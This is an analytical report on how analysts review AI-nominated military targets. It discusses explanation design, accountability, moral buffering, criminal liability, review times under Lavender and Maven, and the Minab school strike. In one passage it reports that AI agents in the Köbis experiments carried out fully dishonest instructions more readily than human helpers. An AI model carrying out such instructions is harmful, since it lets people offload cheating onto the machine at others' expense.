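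*From Transparency to Agency* (Hogue, 2026) compared a simpler system with an interactive one that explained how it detected camouflaged objects. The 150 participants found the interactive system more engaging, but they did not understand it significantly better and trusted it only a little more. Asking users whether they like the explanations could therefore give designers a misleadingly good result.

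The most relevant evidence comes from the Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system, in which more detailed information made soldiers less averse to the software. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but the abstract doesn't report what share of wrong nominations soldiers rejected. If explanations only made soldiers more willing to approve what the software proposed, as they did with Bansal's participants, soldiers would approve more wrong nominations along with more correct ones.

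*From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project on object detection for the military, plans an experiment to test whether explanations help users judge when to trust the software or lead them to rely on it too much. Few developers run such tests. A 2025 survey is titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

### Explanations that people can check

Some explanations help people reject wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

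Five studies tested 731 people in total, and most of the studies involved finding the right exit from a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve, people who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong answers. They only had to follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because following the words through the maze took so much effort. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

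These explanations failed partly because they gave reasons for an answer without making it much easier to test. A reader still had to read the whole beer review to know whether the highlighted words were representative, and a clinician still had to examine the lungs. Designers would do well to ask whether a reviewer can use an explanation to find out that the answer is wrong.

However, a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. An analyst can rarely prove that a truck is a launcher, and the evidence in her file may be false.

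In the DeepMind study, which used a messier task, Jain and colleagues gave checkers different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. On the 280 hard sentences, only the version with search results and selected quotations but no verdict significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these checkers were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made checkers significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

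When the researchers repeated the test with more practised checkers, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence score did harm. Professional analysts may resemble the practised checkers more than the beginners. But the AI was right on only slightly more than half of the test sentences, so its verdicts might have been more useful on other material.

*AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that people who knew more about AI used visual explanations to verify matches. They outperformed people who knew less, although they spent less time on the explanations.

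### What this means for a target file

Suppose software nominates a building as a barracks, with a score of 0.94 and the explanation that the building's layout and database entry match those of other barracks. The explanation doesn't help the analyst find out whether soldiers still live there.

A more useful file would give the source of each claim, link to the original report or image, and make it obvious if three reports all repeat one informant. It would also give the date on which somebody last observed the building, not just the date of the database entry, since an old entry that a clerk copied last week would look new. An analyst who saw that the latest picture was 14 months old could then ask for another. The observation date can therefore reveal a possible shared error that a confidence score would hide.

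Finally, the file would list *contrary evidence*, such as washing lines on the roof or the absence of military vehicles. Someone has to look for this, since software built to find barracks may not search for signs of families. The file would also need to record what had been searched, because an empty list could mean either that nothing was found or that nobody looked. The analyst can check the evidence she is given far more easily than she can discover what the software left out.

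These proposals are inferred from experiments with mazes and fact-checking. No experiment described here has tested whether such a file helps analysts catch false nominations. The file would also be of little use to an analyst who lacked access to the original reports or had no time to open them.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn 30 intelligence reports into a page of clear prose, which may save an analyst hours. But it may also present a tentative claim as fact, a risk that a score or heatmap does not create. For example, an informant may have reported that a building was "possibly" in military use in March, and the summary may state that reporting confirms military use. The analyst can read that sentence in seconds but may have to search all 30 reports to find the missing "possibly". If the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues is right, she will often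 accept the summary.

Well-written explanations may make an analyst more confident without making her more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model increased people's confidence in its answers but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. Their confidence rose during the task, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after.

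A language model may also write a convincing justification for a nomination that came from a different program. If the detector labelled a truck a launcher because of a shadow, the language model might still cite the truck's length and position, since an expert would give those reasons. An analyst who finds the justification sensible has learned very little about the detector.

As a partial safeguard, Jain's fact-checking assistant quoted web pages word for word, with links. A targeting summary could quote and link to intelligence reports in the same way, so that an analyst could check each important claim in one step. But a quotation shows only what the informant reported, and the analyst would still have to compare that with independent evidence, such as recent footage of the building.

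## Does responsibility for the decision make reviewers more careful?

An analyst who can open the original reports may not bother to. Armies rely partly on responsibility to make her check them, because if she has to answer for a bad strike, she has a reason to check even when the software is usually right. Experiments partly support this idea, but the effect depends heavily on what she has to answer for.

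### Answering for accuracy, speed or output

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task, in which students had earlier followed about 65% of a computer aid's false instructions. This time they told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for response speed or for tracking the moving target did not reduce these errors. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that accountability improved the students' overall performance, but does not say by how much.

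The difference makes sense, because only students held accountable for accuracy gain anything by comparing the aid's instruction with the gauge. Students held accountable for speed do best by pressing the button as soon as the aid prompts them, which means following it even when it is wrong. Those held accountable for tracking have a reason to leave the gauges to the aid. A commander who holds analysts accountable for the number of targets they process each day could therefore make them check less.

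Output is also much easier to measure than accuracy, since a commander knows by evening how many nominations an analyst has processed.

Accountability is unlikely to eliminate commission errors. In the 2000 experiment, students made these errors partly because they didn't take the other instruments into account and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was better than their own. A conscientious analyst who believes the same of the targeting software may think it is responsible to follow it.

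The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability best encourages self-critical thinking when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and holds views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and an analyst usually knows that her commander wants targets.

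Professionals may also respond less than students to accountability that others impose. In the simulator study with the false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. But if the feeling is what matters, an army can't count on producing it by requiring analysts to sign for their decisions.

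One experiment used a task closer to targeting. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify friends and enemies in a simulation, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but not if they were accountable for their performance. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence about software that seldom fails.

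Being careful also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy worked more slowly and shared more resources with the AI. An army that holds its analysts accountable has to accept fewer decisions per hour from them.

### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, worried that software could weaken the feeling of responsibility. Her example was the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. With older versions, crews had to plan strikes months ahead and could not redirect the missile after launch. Cummings (2003) points out in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* that a controller can give the new missile a different target in flight with a mouse click. In a simulated control station that Cummings describes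 elsewhere, the controller sees missiles and targets on a map of the terrain and redirects the missiles as the battle changes.

Cummings argued that a weapon control interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. The controller is far from the target, sometimes more than 1,000 miles away, and sees symbols instead of people. Because the software proposes or carries out part of the decision, she can also come to think of it as an agent with a will of its own. Airline pilots already ask "Why did it do that?" about their automation. If the software has a good record, the controller may treat it as a legitimate authority and feel that she is only following its recommendation. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) extends the concern to swarms of weapons, which would distance people even further from individual decisions.

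Cummings also gives the medical example of APACHE, a system hospitals use to estimate when treatment has become futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would get used to its accurate predictions and start to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. She also objected to a cheerful cartoon dog that offered help in a military planning tool, because it made planning an attack feel like a game.

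Moral buffering is different from automation bias. An analyst might judge the software's accuracy well, estimate a one in five chance that a house is a family home, and still approve the strike because she does not feel the decision is hers. Better training in how the software fails would not solve this problem.

The argument is plausible, but Cummings did not test it. Her main evidence for the effect of distance is Stanley Milgram's obedience research of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. She reports that 35% refused to continue when the victim was out of sight, and 70% when they could see him. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When he was only in the same room, 60% refused. Distance clearly mattered in either case, but the experiments did not involve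 a computer. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from far away, but people who fire from far away also differ from infantrymen in their training and the danger they face.

Her evidence that people shift responsibility to computers comes from interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The interviews show how the students talked about blame, but not how they would behave with lives at stake.

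Targeting analysts also don't fully fit the description of a distant controller. An analyst thousands of miles away who watches a family's yard on video for a week may know the children by sight. The buffer should be strongest for an analyst who reads only a name, a score and a set of coordinates.

### Do people feel less responsible when a machine advises them?

The closest test of Cummings's idea is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions alone, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. In the morally difficult cases the AI's input influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than alone.

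This supports one part of the moral-buffer argument, since military participants felt less responsible for decisions about killing. But they reported feeling less responsible with the conservative AI as well as the aggressive one, so feeling less responsible need not make people readier to attack. The study also measured the cadets' *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused something, indirectly, without relying on their opinions. This measure rose in the morally difficult cases. The cadets may have felt closely involved in the act while telling researchers that the responsibility was shared.

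The cadets had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may come from having any adviser at all. *Robots in the moral loop* suggests this, because its participants were very open to advice but no more so when it came from a machine. In that study, 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months, then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, and 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human moved in that direction. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again.

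In both studies the cadets weighed known risks to civilians, so neither measured whether they caught mistakes.

Experiments on money and dishonesty are much further from a strike, but they had real consequences for the participants. Nils Köbis and colleagues published a series of them in *Nature* in 2025, with 13 experiments and more than 8,000 people in total, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. Many of them used a die-roll task in which participants earned more for reporting higher rolls, and could either report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could tell the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five were honest. Participants cheated much less when they had to give the machine explicit rules, which forced them to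 spell out any cheating.

AI agents were far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions. But when people gave written instructions, they did not consistently ask AI agents to cheat more than they asked other people to.

Köbis's participants are better compared with commanders than with analysts. They wanted the dishonest result because it paid them, whereas analysts presumably don't want to kill civilians. A commander can demand more targets, or lower the score at which software nominates someone, without having to say "include people we are less sure about".

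*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* found something similar when people divided money with a stranger. Those who involved an AI gave the stranger significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. However, participants could choose whether to involve the AI, which analysts rarely can, and those who did may already have differed from the others.

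### Who gets the blame?

Analysts also respond to what happens to them after a mistake. An analyst who approves a wrong nomination can say that the software, the database and her colleagues all supported it, but if she rejects a correct one, she made that decision alone, and a launcher she dismissed may fire the next morning.

Suppose that a wrong approval would do an analyst's career ten times as much damage as a wrong rejection, but that only 2% of wrong approvals are traced to her, compared with half of wrong rejections. If she cared only about her career, she would approve any nomination she thought less than 71% likely to be wrong. If half of wrong approvals were traced to her as well, she would approve only those she thought less than 9% likely to be wrong. Few analysts care only about their careers, but the same incentives affect how much effort they put into checking and which of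 them get promoted.

A 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer provides some evidence for this asymmetry in medicine. In it, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard treatment, they judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected it. Soldiers' superiors may not judge as the public does, but in a targeting cell that approves most nominations, approval is the equivalent of standard treatment.

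The organisation can strengthen these incentives unintentionally. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors turn careful review into routine acceptance. Rank may make refusal even harder. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. The study did not involve automation, and a nomination is not an order, but an analyst may hesitate to contradict software that her commanders have bought and praised.

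The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over a system but takes the blame for an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and the institutions behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 also fits, because Central Command blamed the soldiers and did not explain the Patriot system's error.

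Operators sometimes share the blame with the AI. Longin (2023) cites strong evidence that people judge AI systems to be as responsible as humans for traffic decisions they make together, and that they judge an autonomous medical AI to share responsibility with the supervising clinician. Institutions may have stronger reasons than the public to blame an individual, because blaming the software would also implicate whoever bought it.

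Moral buffering and the moral crumple zone are compatible, because moral buffering concerns how a reviewer feels when she decides and the moral crumple zone concerns how other people judge her afterwards. An Israeli officer who approves a nomination within seconds may feel that the machine chose the target, and then find that the army describes the decision as entirely human. Most wrong approvals will never be judged in this way. When one becomes a scandal, as with the school in Minab, people argue over how much of the blame belongs to the software, the records or the staff. An analyst faces a small chance of heavy blame, which is unlikely to be on her mind as she reviews the fortieth nomination of a shift.

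Cummings suggested involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in a group. This would make it clearer who is responsible for a strike, but it would also remove colleagues who might have different evidence.

### The threat of prosecution

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, shows why a reviewer who approves an attack on civilians is unlikely to go to prison as a war criminal if she honestly believed the machine's nomination. The threat of prison is therefore a weak reason to dismiss concerns about automation bias.

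Coco imagines a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and prompts its operator to authorize fire, which she does. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. The operator thought the car was military, so she did not know its occupants were civilians or intend to attack civilians. An honest mistake rules out the crime even if it is unreasonable, though a court may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

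Some authorities use a broader standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted *recklessness*, which means seeing that a bad result is possible and going ahead anyway. This could cover an analyst who suspected that the software was wrong but approved the strike. It would usually not cover one who trusted the software so much that she never considered it might be wrong. The law would then treat an analyst who noticed a problem more severely than one who never looked, which would give analysts little incentive to check.

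Prosecuting her commander would not be easy either. Commanders can be liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but if the analyst lacked the necessary intent, it is doubtful that there was a crime for the commander to prevent.

The aftermath of the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows the same limits in a case without AI. An American gunship crew mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

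Reprimands and lost promotions can still make people careful, and military law often punishes neglect of duty as well as deliberate crimes. But these penalties also depend on someone discovering the error. In the example of the career-minded analyst, tracing 50% of her wrong approvals back to her instead of 2% had the same effect as making the penalty 25 times as severe.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making negligence a crime when people use automated weapons, with lighter sentences than for deliberate attacks. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would, so an operator could no longer escape liability just by trusting the machine. This would give reviewers a reason to look for mistakes they don't yet suspect, though it might also lead them to reject correct nominations to protect themselves. It would do little about an error repeated in every record available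 to the analyst. If she also couldn't get another drone flight, a court could reasonably find that she had taken all the care she could.

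## How long do analysts have to review a machine-nominated target?

A court judging an analyst's care would also want to know how much time she had. Militaries rarely publish review times. Most of the public evidence about Israel comes from unnamed officers. The American evidence mostly concerns how many targets a team can handle, so it is little help in estimating how long anyone spent on each one.

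### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which investigated, with the news site Local Call, the system that scored Gaza's residents as possible members of armed groups. The investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and added that he did dozens a day.

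In those 20 seconds, B. checked only that the person was a man, and hearing a voice was enough to confirm it. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. More time on the same check would not have helped, because confirming that someone is male does not show whether he is a fighter.

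Sixty 20-second checks take only 20 minutes. B. may have had many other duties, but his account suggests that the reviews were short mainly because the army required so little checking, rather than because he lacked time. Another officer defended the short reviews, saying that a junior militant, unlike a senior commander, was not worth an intelligence officer's time. The army still had to estimate expected civilian harm separately before a strike.

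The officers also said that the army came to trust Lavender's scores after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand, about two weeks into the war, and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Suppose that Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that 20 of those 100 were women. Checking only that each target was male would remove the 20 women and pass the 80 men, so 8.2% of the 980 approvals would be wrong.

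Lavender's real error rate may have been higher. The system marked 37,000 people at its peak. A sample of several hundred is enough to measure the error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the score threshold in use at the time. B. said that commanders shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-scoring people. People who qualify only under a lower threshold look less like known fighters, so more of them are probably civilians. The staff who checked the sample may also have used some of the same data as the software, and so missed any errors they shared with it.

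### What the Israeli military and later reports said

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that the people in it were not confirmed targets.

Part of this denial seems to conflict with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people make the final decisions.

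The IDF's order that analysts examine each target independently does not show what they did in the first weeks of the war, and the IDF's statement gives no review time. Elliott (2024) points out in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published a more varied account, based on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender, or from Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war, the military cut this to one.

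One person told the Post that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin think the early reports were "likely incorrect" in suggesting that operators had only seconds to decide. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, and they cite the Post's article. The article counts against the idea that *every* review took seconds, but it also supports B.'s description of the male-only check and reports cases with even less scrutiny. The role of commanders doesn't rule out very short reviews either, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate may well decide that analysts need not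 look further.

Both sides agree that software helped to compile information on suspected militants and that officers had to approve targets. They disagree about whether the software's output was a starting point for analysis or, in practice, the decision itself. Most plausibly, review times varied greatly and some checks on low-ranking men took seconds. Nobody outside the military knows how common such brief checks were. The Post and +972 may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

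### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The study drew on interviews with people involved and a visit to one exercise.

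This compares the cells' efficiency, but Probasco does not report how many wrong targets either one approved. The exercises also used practice targets, so nobody was trying to hide among civilians.

A smaller cell is not necessarily less careful, because much of the old work was not analysis. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places, whereas Maven puts the data on one map.

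Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they allow an estimate of how much time analysts might have. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes of work, three of them spent on analysis. CSIS reports that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast, which would leave ten minutes. If the software did most of the gathering, the analyst could think for longer than before and still finish far sooner. CSIS also relays an official's estimate that language models bring a further fivefold increase. That would leave two minutes, less than the analysis alone once took. The analyst would have more time than this if the speed-up comes partly from doing tasks in parallel, as it may. Still, time saved on gathering data may not always go into checking it.

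Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. More people would probably share the work, and some decisions take far longer. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says the corps showed it could complete its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours.

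The corps also used Maven to help Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. It passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of a book by Katrina Manson.

Manson also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. According to GZERO Media, he had little idea why the software had flagged them. Accepting a detection does not approve a strike, and colleagues may examine the target later, but his clicks still matter if those colleagues treat the accepted label as settled.

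### A thousand targets in a day

During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. That is one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't follow that anyone had 86 seconds to review a target. A car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes many hours to build, because it builds many at once. The same relationship holds for target files:

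*files under review at once = files finished per hour × hours spent on each*

At 1,000 strikes a day, analysts finish about 42 files an hour. If each file takes one analyst two hours, about 83 analysts must be on duty at any time. If each takes five minutes, four are enough. The pace of strikes is compatible with either, so it is evidence of haste only when combined with the number of analysts. Analysts must also review the nominations they reject, which a count of strikes leaves out.

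Elliott estimates how long military lawyers had to review each target in Gaza. Israel said it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If one lawyer reviewed each target, they would have had about 17 minutes per target, which Elliott considers too little for diligent review at such a pace. A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that legal review of every file is good practice but not always possible or required. If officers approved some targets without a lawyer, the lawyers would have had more time for the rest.

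The calculation also assumes that all the work took place during those 100 hours, but militaries usually prepare many targets long before a war. The Post describes an Israeli "target bank" that analysts had built over years, confirming each entry with at least two independent sources. In peacetime they added about 50 targets in Gaza a year. When the bank ran low during the war, the military used Gospel to refill it, and a former chief of staff said the software could produce 100 targets a day.

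If other campaigns follow this pattern, the first day is a poor guide to how long analysts have later. An opening attack can draw on files that took months to prepare, whereas strikes in the tenth week may depend more on nominations from that morning. Analysts will also be more tired by then. The American campaign in Iran lasted long enough for this to matter. *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon, the initial campaign, Operation Epic Fury, ended on 5 May. But American forces were still attacking in July, when *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) described a round that lasted more than two hours. It is unclear how many of the later targets came from prewar lists.

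A target file prepared early can go out of date, even if analysts reviewed it carefully. This risk became prominent after the strike on the school in Minab on the war's first day.

### How accurate is Maven now?

How much checking a nomination needs depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Livingstone repeats Pentagon figures of about 60% correct identification for Maven and 84% for human analysts. These figures became public in 2024 and are best treated as historical, because Maven had already changed a great deal by then. In Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus, though during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed.

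Newer public accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS gives recent numbers for Maven's speed, users and data sources, but none for its accuracy. It says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which may be true, but it gives no error rates to support this. The software used over Iran could be much more accurate than 60%, but without a newer test nobody outside the programme can say by how much.

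A single new figure might not settle the matter, because accuracy depends on the place. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and tanks with their turrets blown off also caused problems. Soldiers in the American exercises noticed that accuracy fell when the weather changed, and developers were able to improve the algorithm. Probasco's study lists this among the advantages of having soldiers and developers work together.

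When accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, 1,000 detections contain 700 errors instead of 300. If a reviewer's commander still expects 1,000 reviews a day, she has the same amount of time to find more than twice as many mistakes.

### What hurry does to a reviewer

Most experiments on time pressure give people only seconds to decide. Time pressure made people worse at matching faces and more willing to declare a match. *What is Human in Judgment* can't isolate the effect of time, because its harder rounds allowed less time and also hid more of each aircraft. None of this research establishes how many more errors an analyst would catch in an hour than in three minutes.

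A hurried analyst will probably still rely more on the software, even if she judges its accuracy perfectly. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, while an analyst would be right 95% of the time with an afternoon to investigate but only 70% of the time with 20 seconds. With so little time, her best policy is to accept whatever the software proposes unless she sees something plainly wrong. This isn't automation bias, but her check adds almost nothing, and training her to be more sceptical could make the results worse. Only more time or better evidence would help, and she depends on her commander for both.

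Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer who works on military AI, writes in *The Triage Trap* that time limits can turn approval into a formality. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. In one training exercise, an AI system watching hotel cameras lost track of a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst needed both time to do this and a reason to look again.

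Talbert accepts that some decisions have to be fast, such as those about incoming missiles. Most decisions about nominated targets are different because the attacker often sets the deadline. A launcher may be about to fire, but B. and his colleagues were reviewing men whom the army intended to bomb at home at night, and he said the pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets.

Wolf acknowledges that longer reviews are a military disadvantage because the same number of operators will process fewer targets. The law allows commanders to consider this when they decide what checks are feasible, but they must also consider how many civilians a longer review would save. To do that, they need some idea of how many more errors operators would catch with the extra time.

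### What would be worth measuring

An average review time would be more informative than the number of targets struck, but it could still hide large differences between reviews. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours would fit a unit in which nearly every review took three minutes or one in which nearly every review took hours. A military should record the median review time and the times of the shortest tenth of reviews, separately for vehicles, buildings and people, because 20 seconds may be enough to check a clear picture of a truck but not to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group.

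It would also help to know whether reviewers slow down when something is wrong, as the Berlin students who caught the false diagnosis did. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on every file for a week probably isn't checking them, although the files could all be equally easy.

Which sources reviewers open matters more than how long they spend, since an analyst can spend an hour rereading the software's summary. A log of opened sources can at least show that she looked at nothing else. It should count independent sources, so that three reports from one informant count as one. Israel's reported cut from two pieces of human intelligence to one is a count of this kind, and it is better evidence of how the protection changed than any review time.

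The share of nominations that reviewers reject is also useful if the military has estimated how often the software is wrong. Even if every rejection is correct,

*catch rate ≤ share of nominations rejected ÷ share that are wrong*

If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A high rejection rate is much weaker evidence of how many errors they catch, because many of the rejected nominations may have been correct. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send proposed targets back. His account is evidence that reviewers can refuse a target, but without a count of refusals, we can't use it to put an upper limit on how many errors get through.

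These figures should not be difficult to collect. Maven already handles every step from a target's first detection to the commander's approval in one program, so the American military could probably record when an analyst opened each file, what else she opened, and whether she accepted the nomination.

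## Which wrong nominations are reported to have passed human review?

Logs like these could settle much of the dispute over the deadliest reported strike of the war in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while teachers were sending the children home. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, as last updated on 8 October. It has names for all 157, of whom 123 were children, none older than 13. Iranian officials had earlier announced 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 in April.

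Reuters reported on 5 March that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that by September the US military had tightened its targeting procedures and added AI checks, but had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. Most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

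### The building and its record

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a fence was built to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post report from the same day, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), found that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, which is based on a Reuters investigation, reports that the school also had a website.

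The American target record did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and assigns an office to update each one. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for this site was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. If insiders are unsure which office was responsible, each could easily have assumed that the other was checking. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder, and its replacement is years late.

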